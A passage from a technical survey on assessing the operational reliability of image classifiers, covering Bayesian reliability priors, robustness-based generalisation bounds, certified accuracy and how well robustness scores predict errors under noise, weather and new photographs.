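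The same approach can give the probability that the classifier will make no errors over a future period. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case values for this probability. In the example with θ = 0.9, the lowest probability that the next 1,000 inputs will also be free of errors is about 0.88. The worst case puts the remaining tenth of the belief at a λ of about 0.0008, because a much less reliable classifier would probably have failed already and a more reliable one would be less likely to fail on the next 1,000 inputs.

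### Whether verification supplies the prior

The result now depends on p₀ and θ. In section 4.2 of the framework, Zhao and colleagues take both from their example of inputs along a line. p₀ is the share of the line that proofs do not cover, and θ is the assessor's confidence in the tool and the labels.

Verification therefore produces p₀ but not θ. Zhao and colleagues say that estimating θ rigorously is an open challenge and may require expert judgement and records of how often verification tools fail. Some of those records now exist, such as the error counts from the annual verification competition, but there are none for the assumptions about labels and the operational profile. An assessor might be 95% sure of the tool, 90% sure of the labels and 90% sure of the profile. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is then at most 25%, so θ is at least 0.75, but the figures for the labels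 and the profile are guesses. As the table shows, raising θ from 0.75 to 0.9 would reduce the number of tests needed by more than 1,200.

The value of p₀ is a bigger problem. If the proofs cover 95% of the line, p₀ is 0.05. A belief that λ is at most 0.05 allows every value between 0.001 and 0.05, so the worst-case confidence that λ is below 0.001 is zero, however many failure-free tests follow. For p₀ to be 0.0001, as in the worked example, the proofs would have to cover 99.99% of operational inputs.

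For images, the covered share is close to zero. MNIST test images are so far apart that a verified neighbourhood with a radius of 0.1 around one of them contains none of the others. Proofs around all the known images would cover almost none of the digits that arrive in operation, so p₀ would be close to 1. The example shows how a proof could limit λ in principle, but it does not give a usable prior for an image classifier.

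Zhao and colleagues suggest a second source of prior confidence. They split λ into the error that no classifier could avoid, the extra error of the best network with the chosen architecture, and the extra error of the trained network compared with that best one. Good development work aims to reduce the last two to zero, and an assessor might have some confidence that it has succeeded. Zhao and colleagues support this by citing research on finding globally optimal networks. But a network that is optimal on its training data can still make errors on new inputs, and the framework includes no method for turning development practices into a number.

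In 2021, Zhao and colleagues wrote that their earlier Bayesian work on autonomous systems had not shown where the prior knowledge would come from, and they presented the cell-based estimate as a source. That estimate covers the whole input space in two dimensions, but the published figures are a poor basis for a prior. In the running example, the method gave a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0049, although the test error was 0.018. An assessor who took θ and p₀ from that bound would be at least 97.5% confident that λ is below 0.01 before running any operational tests.

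Operational tests would probably correct this mistake, because if λ is 0.018, the chance of 200 tests without an error is only 2.6%. But the tests can correct it only if they are separate from the evidence behind the prior. An assessor who builds neighbourhoods around 1,000 labelled images and then counts the same images as 1,000 failure-free tests has used the images twice.

### Tests that depend on one another

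The formulas above treat test results as independent. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported a belief that dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but they called for further studies, preferably conservative ones. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that the effect can be large.

Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that an error follows an error. If this probability equals λ, the tests are independent. If it is higher, errors cluster, as they might when a vehicle drives into fog. The assessor states how confident they are that the tests are independent, and the method again finds the worst case.

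If the tests are perfectly dependent, every test has the same result as the first. A classifier with a λ just above 0.001 then passes any number of tests with probability 0.999. The table applies the model to the earlier example, with θ = 0.9, p₀ = 0.0001 and p = 0.001. In the last column, the assessor assigns a 1% probability to the tests being positively dependent, and in the worst case that dependence is perfect.

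| Failure-free tests | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 81.8% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 37.8% |

Beyond about 4,500 tests, further tests without failure lower confidence. A classifier with a λ of 0.0001 has a 0.7% chance of getting through 50,000 independent tests without an error. A perfect run that long is easier to explain by a flaw in the testing. Salako and Zhao mention unrepresentatively easy test cases and checking procedures that miss failures. For example, an image classifier's test photographs might all come from one sunny afternoon.

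Confidence levels off below certainty, instead of falling in this way, if θ is the assessor's belief that the software never fails. For example, with θ = 0.7 and a 10% belief in dependence, confidence can never exceed 87.5%. This exception is meant for simple programs such as the protection system of a nuclear reactor. An image classifier can hardly qualify, because even the best possible classifier will get some ambiguous images wrong.

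A few errors can support more confidence than none, because a single error followed by correct answers rules out perfect dependence. With enough further tests, confidence can then approach certainty again. An assessor can reduce the initial doubt by collecting tests on different days and in different places, and by adding a few inputs with known errors to check that the annotators notice them.

### Changes to the classifier or the profile

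Early results in conservative Bayesian inference assumed that the software and its operational profile stay the same. If either changes, a failure-free record may no longer support the same reliability claim. Suppose that 3,000 tests have shown λ to be below 0.001, and that 1% of inputs then come from a new type of camera. If the classifier gets all of these wrong, λ could rise to about 0.011, and the old tests don't rule this out.

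Later work reuses some of the old evidence after a change. Salako and Zhao describe extensions from 2020 and 2021 in which the assessor states how confident they are that the system is no worse in the new situation than in the old. The old failure-free record then supports the new claim to that extent. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, more recent studies apply such arguments to autonomous vehicles that change over time, including cases with little data from after the change.

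A better robustness score is not enough to justify the "no worse" assumption for a retrained classifier. Adversarial training, for example, can make a network more robust but less accurate. An assessor who carried over the old network's failure-free record because of the robustness gain would then claim reliability that the new network no longer has. To support the assumption, the developer can run both networks on the same fresh operational inputs and label those on which they disagree, since only these inputs can make their error rates differ.

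Another approach, confidence bootstrapping, limits exposure while there is little evidence. The operator starts with a small deployment and calculates a conservative lower bound on the probability that the next stage will be free of failures. Each stage without a failure raises the bound and can justify a larger next stage. For a classifier, someone has to check the labels during each stage, because a misclassification that causes no accident would otherwise count as a success.

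## What local stability guarantees mathematically

Perturbed copies of an image cannot replace new operational inputs, but a classifier's stability around known inputs might still limit how often it errs on new ones. Learning theorists have proved several theorems that give such limits. Most start from the training error, the share of training inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

Low training error alone does not guarantee accuracy on new images. A lookup classifier that stores its training images with their labels, and answers "dog" for every other image, has zero training error but is wrong about almost every new image that does not show a dog. A theorem that guarantees accuracy on new images therefore needs a condition that excludes this classifier. Local stability can be that condition, because the lookup classifier's answer switches from "cat" to "dog" as soon as a stored image of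 a cat changes slightly.

### From stable regions to expected error

In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) divide the set of labelled inputs into K regions without looking at the training data. In their main example, inputs in the same region are close together and have the same correct label. Their theorem requires that, within any region containing a training input, the loss at every other input is within τ of the loss at the training input. Under 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, τ is 0 if, in each region that contains training data, the classifier is right on every input or wrong on every input. Otherwise, τ is 1.

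If the n training inputs are independent draws from the operational profile, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|λ − training error| ≤ τ + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

The proof has four steps.

1. Write λ as a sum over regions, each region's probability times its error rate.
2. Replace each probability by the share of training inputs that fell in the region. Since no error rate exceeds 1, this changes the sum by at most the total difference between the shares and the probabilities.
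3. In each region with data, replace the error rate by the average loss at the training inputs. This changes the sum by at most τ and turns it into the training error.
4. Bound the total difference from step 2 with a standard inequality for counts, which gives the square root. The term K ln 2 is the logarithm of 2ᴷ, the number of ways to combine K regions.

Worst-case robustness can satisfy the stability condition. Suppose the classifier keeps its label within distance ε of every training input. If a cell is no wider than ε and contains a training input, every point in it is within ε of that input, so the classifier gives the whole cell one label. Dividing each cell further by correct label makes τ zero. The theorem does not need r-separation, because a nearby input with a different correct label belongs to a different region.

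For two-pixel images and ε = 0.1, there are 100 cells and two labels, so K is 200. With 50,000 training inputs and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.075. A classifier with a training error of 1% would have a λ of at most 8.5%.

Xu and Mannor also cover inputs that depend on one another, such as observations along a robot's path, if the dependence fades fast enough. The uncertainty then shrinks with the fourth root of n. Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for independent inputs.

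"Robustness and Generalization" calls robustness a fundamental property because it proves that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for a learning method to generalise. But this weaker form only requires that, for nearly all large test sets, the average loss is not much higher than the training loss. This nearly restates the definition of generalisation and doesn't involve neighbourhoods.

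### Counting only the regions that contain data

The square root grows with K, which is enormous for images. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced most of this dependence with T, the number of regions that contain at least one training input. Under 0-1 loss, their bound is

λ ≤ training error + τ + (√2 + 1)√(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n

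The proof treats occupied and empty regions separately. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that the occupied regions together have a high probability, which limits the total probability of the empty ones to the remainder. This avoids estimating the probability of every empty region, which would bring back the dependence on K.

Take 50,000 training images, 1,000 regions, 100 of them occupied, and δ = 0.05:

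ln(2K/δ) = ln 40,000 = 10.6

T ln(2K/δ)/n = 100 × 10.6/50,000 = 0.0212

uncertainty = 2.414 × √0.0212 + 2 × 0.0212 = 0.35 + 0.04 = 0.39

Even with perfect stability and no training errors, the theorem guarantees only that λ is at most 39%. A plain test set can give a much smaller margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the error rate on n fresh labelled inputs understates λ by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.012 with 10,000 inputs and 0.39 with ten.

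The older bound is better in this example. The table gives the uncertainty terms for 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05.

| Regions | Occupied | Xu and Mannor | Kawaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 5.27 | 0.52 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.18 | 38 |

With 100 occupied regions, the newer bound is tighter only if there are more than about 6,700 regions in total. In the last row, all 50,000 images fall in different regions and both terms exceed 1, so neither theorem limits λ. The next image may well fall in a new region too, where the classifier's behaviour is unknown.

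### The conflict over the size of regions

The regions must be small enough for the classifier to be stable across each one but large enough for many inputs to fall in the same region, and for images these requirements conflict.

Kawaguchi and colleagues start with cells 0.1 wide. MNIST images have 784 pixels, which makes 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. The newer bound uses the logarithm of this number, which is about 1,800, but with 60,000 training images the uncertainty still exceeds 1 once four cells contain data. Almost every image is probably alone in its cell. The closest two MNIST test images are 0.33 apart, so no two test images can share a cell of this width.

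To get fewer regions, Kawaguchi and colleagues also reduced each image to three numbers by a random projection and divided the results into 100 regions. Fewer than 30 of these contained any of the roughly 60,000 training images. With 29 occupied regions, the newer uncertainty term is 0.16 and the older one is 0.05. They conclude that their bound is significantly tighter here as well, but they base this on the number of regions, not the full formulas.

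Each occupied region now holds about 2,000 images on average, many of which look nothing alike. To keep τ at zero, the classifier would have to be right about all possible images with the same label in such a region, or wrong about all of them. A robustness test with a radius of 0.1 provides no evidence that it is.

An assessor also cannot resolve the conflict by drawing regions around the training images, because the theorems require regions chosen independently of the labelled data used to calculate the training error. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that separate unlabelled images may guide the choice.

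### One mistake in a mixed region

τ describes the worst region that contains training data. Suppose each of 100 occupied regions contains 500 training inputs, and the classifier is right everywhere except in one region, where it errs on 2% of inputs. That region contains both errors and correct answers, so τ is 1 and the bound is useless, although λ may be only about 0.0002.

Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, show that this can happen even to the best possible classifier. When road signs reading 30 and 80 produce the same blurred image, any classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. If a region contains both cases, τ is 1, and dividing the inputs more finely does not help. The paper states this result for any finite division of the overlapping inputs, which is too broad, because regions that also separate inputs by correct label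 can avoid the problem. The classifier could then be right throughout a region containing only blurred 30s and wrong throughout a region containing only blurred 80s. Even with such regions, τ is 1 if the classifier's decision boundary crosses at least one occupied region.

Than and colleagues replace the worst region with a weighted sum over all occupied regions, where each weight is the region's share of the training inputs. They offer three versions. For the example above, with a training error of 0.0002, the bounds before adding the uncertainty term are:

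| Method | Bound before uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Single worst region | 1.0002 |
| Weighted sum of the worst difference in each region | 0.0102 |
| Weighted sum of the average difference in each region | 0.0006 |
| Weighted sum of the error rate in each region | 0.0002 |

The first weighted sum is similar to a version of Xu and Mannor's theorem called pseudo-robustness, which allows some training inputs to violate the stability condition and adds 1/n to the bound for each one. Under 0-1 loss, the violating inputs are those in regions that contain both errors and correct answers, so the penalty in the example is again 0.01.

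The last version resembles the cell method of Zhao and colleagues but deals more carefully with empty regions. The theorem allows for the possibility that the classifier is wrong in all of them, rather than relying on the classifier's own vote there, so the uncertainty term is large. The theorem also requires the true error rate in each occupied region, which robustness tests alone do not provide.

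### Results on ImageNet

Than and colleagues computed their bounds for 20 published image classifiers trained on 1,281,167 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random as centres and assigned every photograph to the nearest one. They also used the validation images to estimate the error rates and differences within each region. The bounds below are for 99% confidence. The last column adds Hoeffding's margin for 50,000 images, 0.7 percentage points, to the test error.

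| Network | Test error | Single worst region | Weighted worst difference | Weighted average difference | Weighted error rate | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 30.2% | 152.7% | 152.7% | 91.7% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 140.0% | 139.8% | 68.1% | 51.8% | 23.5% |
| ResNet152 V2 | 17.7% | 133.7% | 133.3% | 55.2% | 46.8% | 18.4% |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 15.9% | 134.5% | 134.2% | 55.1% | 44.4% | 16.6% |

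Weighting the worst differences barely helps, because nearly every region contains both errors and correct answers. Unlike the older theorems, the last two weighted sums give bounds below 100% for all 20 networks. Without the uncertainty term, the weighted error rate is very close to the test error. For the Swin Transformer, for example, it is 16.3%, compared with a test error of 15.9%.

The closeness of the two figures is weak evidence for the theory, because both come from the same validation images. The weighted error rate is essentially the test error with the regions reweighted to match the training set. Each region has about five validation images, so the local error rates are very imprecise, and the bounds do not account for this. The direct bound uses the same labelled images and is 28 to 32 percentage points lower than those bounds, but it assumes that nobody used the images to choose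 or tune the network.

Than and Phan (2025) removed the stability term in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. They add to the training error an uncertainty term that depends only on the number of training images and how they are spread over the regions. With 200 regions, they report bounds with at least 95% confidence for 30 ImageNet networks of up to 645 million parameters. Choosing the regions' centres at random in pixel space adds 36.7 percentage points to the training error. Choosing them from another network's features adds 32.0 points, and choosing them by clustering the validation images, as in the table, adds 26.5.

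| Network | Training error | Test error | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 BN | 19.2% | 28.4% | 45.7% |
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 3.8% | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| ViT L/16 V1 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 30.0% |

Because the added amount is the same for every network, the bound ranks networks by training error alone. ViT L/16 V1 gets the best bound of the 30, although its test error is higher than ConvNeXt Large's. In the published results, nine of the last ten networks do not fit this pattern for the two better sets of regions, apparently because their bounds are in the wrong rows.

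A more serious problem is that the theorem cannot be true as stated. Than and Phan state that it holds for any trained model if the training inputs are independent and the loss is bounded. The lookup classifier meets these conditions. If it had stored the ImageNet training set, its training error would be zero and the bound would be 26.5%. But it would give every new image the same label and be wrong about 99.9% of them, assuming that the 1,000 classes are equally common.

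The mistake is probably in a step that analyses the sampling error for a fixed network and then averages over the networks that training might produce. Given the trained network, the training images are no longer an independent random sample, because training fitted the network to them. The bound holds for a network chosen without reference to the sample, but Hoeffding's inequality then gives a far smaller margin. All 30 reported bounds exceed the test errors, but the theorem does not justify the 95% confidence.

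The earlier bounds handle the lookup classifier correctly. The classifier is right at each stored image but wrong nearby, so the stability terms rise to nearly 1. In these theorems, stability distinguishes a network that has learned something general from one that has memorised its data, but a labelled test set makes the same distinction with less effort.

### The guarantee from certified accuracy

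Certified accuracy supports a more useful guarantee, which concerns inputs that change after testing. Suppose that each operational input is a slightly altered version of an input from the tested profile, for instance because a new camera records each scene a little differently. If no alteration is larger than ε and none changes the correct label, then

λ after the change ≤ 1 − certified accuracy + sampling error

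The proof is short.

1. Let x be the input as the old camera would have recorded it, y its correct label, and x′ the version that the classifier receives.
2. If x counts towards certified accuracy, the classifier labels x correctly and gives the same label to everything within ε of it.
3. x′ is within ε of x and its correct label is still y, so the classifier labels x′ correctly.
4. An error at x′ is therefore possible only if x does not count towards certified accuracy. The probability of this is one minus certified accuracy in the tested profile, which the assessor estimates from a random sample.

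The alterations may differ between inputs and depend on the classifier, and an attacker may even choose them, as long as each stays within ε. Successive inputs in operation need not be independent, because λ is the probability of an error on a single input. The test sample, however, must be random.

The standard CNN-7 network for CIFAR-10, for example, had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images at a radius of 2/255. Allowing for Hoeffding's margin of 1.2 percentage points, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that λ would be at most 35.2% after any such change.

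If the profile stays the same, the guarantee adds nothing, because certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. The CNN-7 network misclassifies 16.5% of the test images, so with the same margin λ is at most 17.7%. The certificate gives a higher limit of 35.2%, but that limit also holds for every change within the radius.

For changes this general, the result can hardly be improved. An attacker who moved every vulnerable input to an adversarial example would raise the error rate to one minus the true robust accuracy. For the CNN-7 test images, that is between 27.4% and 34.0%, depending on how many of the undecided images are vulnerable. *Concave Certificates* (2026) similarly relates the share of data points with an adversarial example within ε to the worst expected 0-1 loss under distribution shift. A tighter guarantee requires knowing more about the change. For example, *Certifying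 Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) derives lower bounds on accuracy for changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation by applying random changes of the same kind to the input.

The guarantee also fails if the certificates are wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier programs for certifying individual outputs could issue false certificates, which an attacker could exploit. Many relied on power iteration, an approximation that does not guarantee a safe bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved the program itself correct with Dafny, a language for verified software. If up to 1% of the inputs counted as certified had false certificates or changed their correct label, an assessor would have to raise the limit on λ by up to one percentage point.

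### Guarantees of global robustness

Certified accuracy still depends on a sample of neighbourhoods. Some researchers aim for global robustness, which covers the whole input space, but the term has two different meanings.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness as a property to prove for an entire box of inputs. The verifier compares two runs of the network to try to show that inputs within ε of each other always produce outputs within a set tolerance. The comparison has to use scores because only a classifier that gives one label to the whole box could keep its label in every neighbourhood. Any other classifier has a border between labels, and points on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. A network with constant scores passes the test at any tolerance, so a global proof of this kind gives no information about λ without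 separate evidence of accuracy.

The second meaning is statistical and averages over the inputs that occur in use. Wang and colleagues define global versions of their robustness measures this way. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) proposes "tower robustness", named after the rule of probability that an average of averages equals the overall average. It is the probability that, for a random operational input, the classifier assigns that input's correct label to a random point in its neighbourhood. Unlike Zhao's total statistical robustness, it does not count the always-"dog" classifier's stable errors as robust.

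Mu and Lim show that tower robustness equals ordinary accuracy on a blurred profile, in which every operational input has random noise added to it. One minus tower robustness is therefore the λ of a system whose inputs contain exactly this noise. Mu and Lim also prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound. This result is a special case of the guarantee above, with random alterations.

To obtain tighter bounds than certified accuracy gives, they test each sampled input separately. An exact binomial test decides whether the error probability in its neighbourhood is at most κ, with a false-pass rate of at most α. If q is the probability that a random input passes, the bounds are

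(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α) < tower robustness < 1 − κ + κq/(1 − α)

For κ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and q = 0.9, tower robustness lies between 80.1% and 99.9%. The lower bound is looser than necessary because the derivation contains a sign error. Correcting the denominator to 1 − α raises the bound to 88.6%.

A direct estimate is simpler and far more precise. The assessor draws 10,000 labelled operational inputs, adds random noise to each once, and counts the correct answers. The results are independent, and each is correct with probability equal to tower robustness, so Hoeffding's margin of 0.012 applies. This takes 10,000 runs of the classifier, whereas testing each input separately to show that its error probability is at most 1% takes at least 299 runs per input, or about three million in total. The separate tests are worthwhile when the assessor wants to know how many inputs have fragile neighbourhoods,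 which the average does not show.

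## Whether robustness scores predict errors in changed conditions and under attack

The guarantee from certified accuracy covers only changes within the tested radius, and fog, a new camera or a different photographer usually changes an image by much more. Classifiers with better robustness scores might still make fewer errors after such changes, and researchers have checked this on hundreds of networks. Robustness scores are closely related to errors on images with added random noise, but only loosely related to errors on new photographs. Under attack, the scores are evidence only about the kinds of change that the tests covered.

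### Random noise and the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares a classifier's error rate in noise with the distance from an image to the nearest image it misclassifies. The noise is Gaussian, which changes each colour value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values.

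If the boundary between the correct label and the others is flat, as in a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines exactly how far an input is from that boundary.

1. Only movement directly towards the boundary can cause an error, because movement parallel to the boundary never crosses it.
2. The part of the noise in that direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many colour values the image has.
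3. The classifier errs when this part exceeds d, the distance to the boundary. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233 from the image. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from it. A 1% error rate under large random changes thus implies an error about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy. If all 3,072 colour values matter equally, an attacker can reach that error by changing each value by 0.233/√3,072 = 0.0042, about one of its 255 steps.

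Lowering the error rate in noise increases d, the distance to the nearest error, only slowly. Reducing the rate from one noisy copy in a hundred to one in a million would only about double d, to 0.475. For the classifier to withstand a change of 8/255 in every value, d would have to be 1.74, which corresponds to an error rate in noise of about 10⁻⁶⁷. Robustness at that radius is therefore a far stricter requirement than any practical reliability target for random noise.

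The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

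Single images can deviate more from the formula. At σ = 0.08, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for poodles.

### From a small neighbourhood to large noise

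An assessor can use the formula to infer from errors on noisy copies of an image that there are errors close to the image itself. The reverse inference, that a classifier with no errors close to an image will make few errors on noisy copies, fails if the boundary is not flat. Suppose a classifier is right at every point within a distance of 1 from an image and wrong everywhere beyond. The nearest error is more than four times as far away as in the first example, yet at σ = 0.1 the classifier gets almost every noisy copy wrong, because the copies lie about 5.5 from the image.

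Ford and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a real network. Adversarial training made an MNIST classifier more robust to small changes but did not improve its performance on noisy images.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape. If a classifier errs on a share μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This distance is measured from the noisy copies, so a proof that the original image's neighbourhood contains no errors does not limit μ.

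Robustness to random noise and robustness to attack often improve together. PRBench found that adversarial training made correct predictions more stable under noise, and Ford and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10. They also tested several published defences that had only hidden useful gradients from attacks, and none improved accuracy in noise. Testing with random noise is therefore a quick way to check a surprisingly good result under attack.

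Robustness to noise can depend on how the equipment saves images. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images, which raised its accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over five noise levels. On a published version of the noisy images, saved as compressed JPEG files, the noise-trained network scored only 40.3%, compared with 36.6% for the ordinary one. At the strongest noise level, compression cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%. If the deployed camera compresses its images, the assessor should add the noise before compression and test the compressed files.

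### Simulated weather

Fog and low contrast change many pixels together, and training for robustness can make a classifier worse at handling them. Adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Training on noise lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy in simulated fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. An overall corruption score can obscure such losses. Both training methods improved the average over all the benchmark's corruptions, because the gains on noise and blur outweighed the losses on fog and contrast.

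### Newly collected photographs

Comparisons on new photographs have to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, since a more accurate network usually does better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. They first fitted a curve, β, that predicts a network's accuracy on new images from its accuracy on the standard test set. The curve is based on 78 networks trained without any special measures for robustness. A network's effective robustness is then

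effective robustness = accuracy on new images − β(standard accuracy)

If the curve predicts 64% for a network and it scores 66%, its effective robustness is two percentage points.

For ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet data collection, standard accuracy predicted the new accuracy almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding. Taori and colleagues then calculated effective robustness under PGD attacks in the same way and compared it with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05, so once standard accuracy was known, robustness to attack provided practically no further information about errors on ImageNetV2. For simulated corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, the correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between networks.

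The best evidence in favour of robustness scores came from video. Taori and colleagues grouped frames that look alike to people and counted a classifier as right only if it labelled every frame in a group correctly. This resembles a robustness test with natural changes. On the two video collections, the effective robustness of adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points. But these networks also had lower standard accuracy, and adversarially trained ResNet-50s were right on 8.5 and 0.7 percentage points fewer groups than ordinarily trained ones.

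That second comparison matters more for reliability, because λ counts errors, not the loss of accuracy. Taori and colleagues illustrate the difference with two hypothetical classifiers. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on new images, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The first loses less accuracy, but the second makes fewer errors in both conditions.

### Larger comparisons

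The largest of these comparisons, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), evaluated 706 networks, nearly all adversarially trained, under 23 changes to the data, including new photographs and simulated noise, blur and weather. A network's accuracy under attack on standard images predicted its accuracy under attack on changed images, with an r² above 0.9 for most changes. Both figures measure performance under attack, so an assessor who expects fog and no attacker cannot use this result to predict ordinary accuracy. Accuracy under attack had no evident correlation with ordinary accuracy on changed images for CIFAR-10, and only a weak one for ImageNet.

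Published results for 20 leading CIFAR-10 networks show that the attack score adds little to predictions of accuracy on the changed images. Accuracy under attack ranges from 43.3% to 70.7%, but every network's accuracy on the changed images is between 16.2 and 18.9 percentage points below its standard accuracy. Subtracting 18 points from standard accuracy would therefore predict each network's accuracy on those images to within two points, without any robustness test.

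Two other networks, trained specifically to handle corrupted images, are even stronger evidence against using the attack score to predict accuracy on changed images. Their accuracy under attack was only 0.1% and 1.0%, but they labelled 80.3% and 83.5% of the changed images correctly, compared with 79.0% for the best of the 20 robust networks.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet networks trained in many ways. They gave each network three robustness scores: its accuracy under attack, on corrupted images and on pictures in other styles, each divided by its standard accuracy. Across all the networks, the score under attack had no statistically significant correlation with either of the other two. Dividing by standard accuracy removes its influence less thoroughly than Taori and colleagues' fitted curve does, but the conclusion is similar.

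The group averages below compare ordinary networks with matching networks trained differently. "Other styles" covers paintings, sketches, silhouettes and similar pictures. The last column is the average accuracy multiplied by the average score for other styles, so it is approximate.

| Type of training | Standard accuracy | Score under attack | Score for other styles | Accuracy on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
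| Adversarial | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 49% → 47% |
| Self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 47% → 61% |
| Long training with a recipe called A1 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 41% → 25% |
| Vision-language | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 45% → 74% |

Self-supervised networks, which first learn from images without labels, improved on both scores. Hesse and colleagues think that larger training collections are probably part of the reason, so the gain in robustness to attack may not have caused the other gain. Vision-language networks, which learn from images paired with text, were easier to attack but labelled far more of the unfamiliar pictures correctly. Their training data may have included similar pictures, although Hesse and colleagues found that these networks did better than others trained on comparably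 large collections.

The A1 result is a reason to be cautious about the attack score. These networks kept 47% of their accuracy under attack but only 6% on corrupted images, some of them noisy. Given the relation between noise and nearby errors, the attacks may have missed errors in these networks. Hesse and colleagues report that AutoAttack, a stronger attack, led to very similar conclusions overall.

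### Where adversarial training helps

Adversarial training helps with some kinds of change but not others. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet networks on ten image collections. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly after ordinary training and after adversarial training at a radius of 4/255.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B |
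|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 75.9 → 66.1 | 75.8 → 73.4 | 83.4 → 76.8 |
| ImageNetV2 (repeat collection) | 63.3 → 53.0 | 61.6 → 60.4 | 72.3 → 64.5 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 17.9 → 9.1 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 25.5 → 15.5 |
| ImageNet-V (changed viewpoints) | 12.5 → 7.5 | 13.3 → 9.4 | 20.2 → 11.8 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and similar) | 35.4 → 40.3 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 46.6 → 53.5 |
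| Stylised photographs | 7.4 → 13.2 | 10.9 → 22.2 | 17.9 → 22.7 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on paintings and stylised photographs but reduced it on new photographs and unfamiliar viewpoints. The study attributes this to networks relying more on shape and less on texture after adversarial training. That would help with a painted dog, which keeps its shape but loses the texture of fur, and hurt with a chair seen from below, which has an unfamiliar shape.

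The gains are large enough to matter to a developer whose classifier will be used on drawings or paintings. ViT-B's accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on the ImageNet-R pictures and fell by only 2.4 points on the standard test. But adversarial training lowered accuracy in all nine comparisons involving changes that a vehicle's camera is more likely to record. It also didn't help the ground vehicle that read traffic signs.

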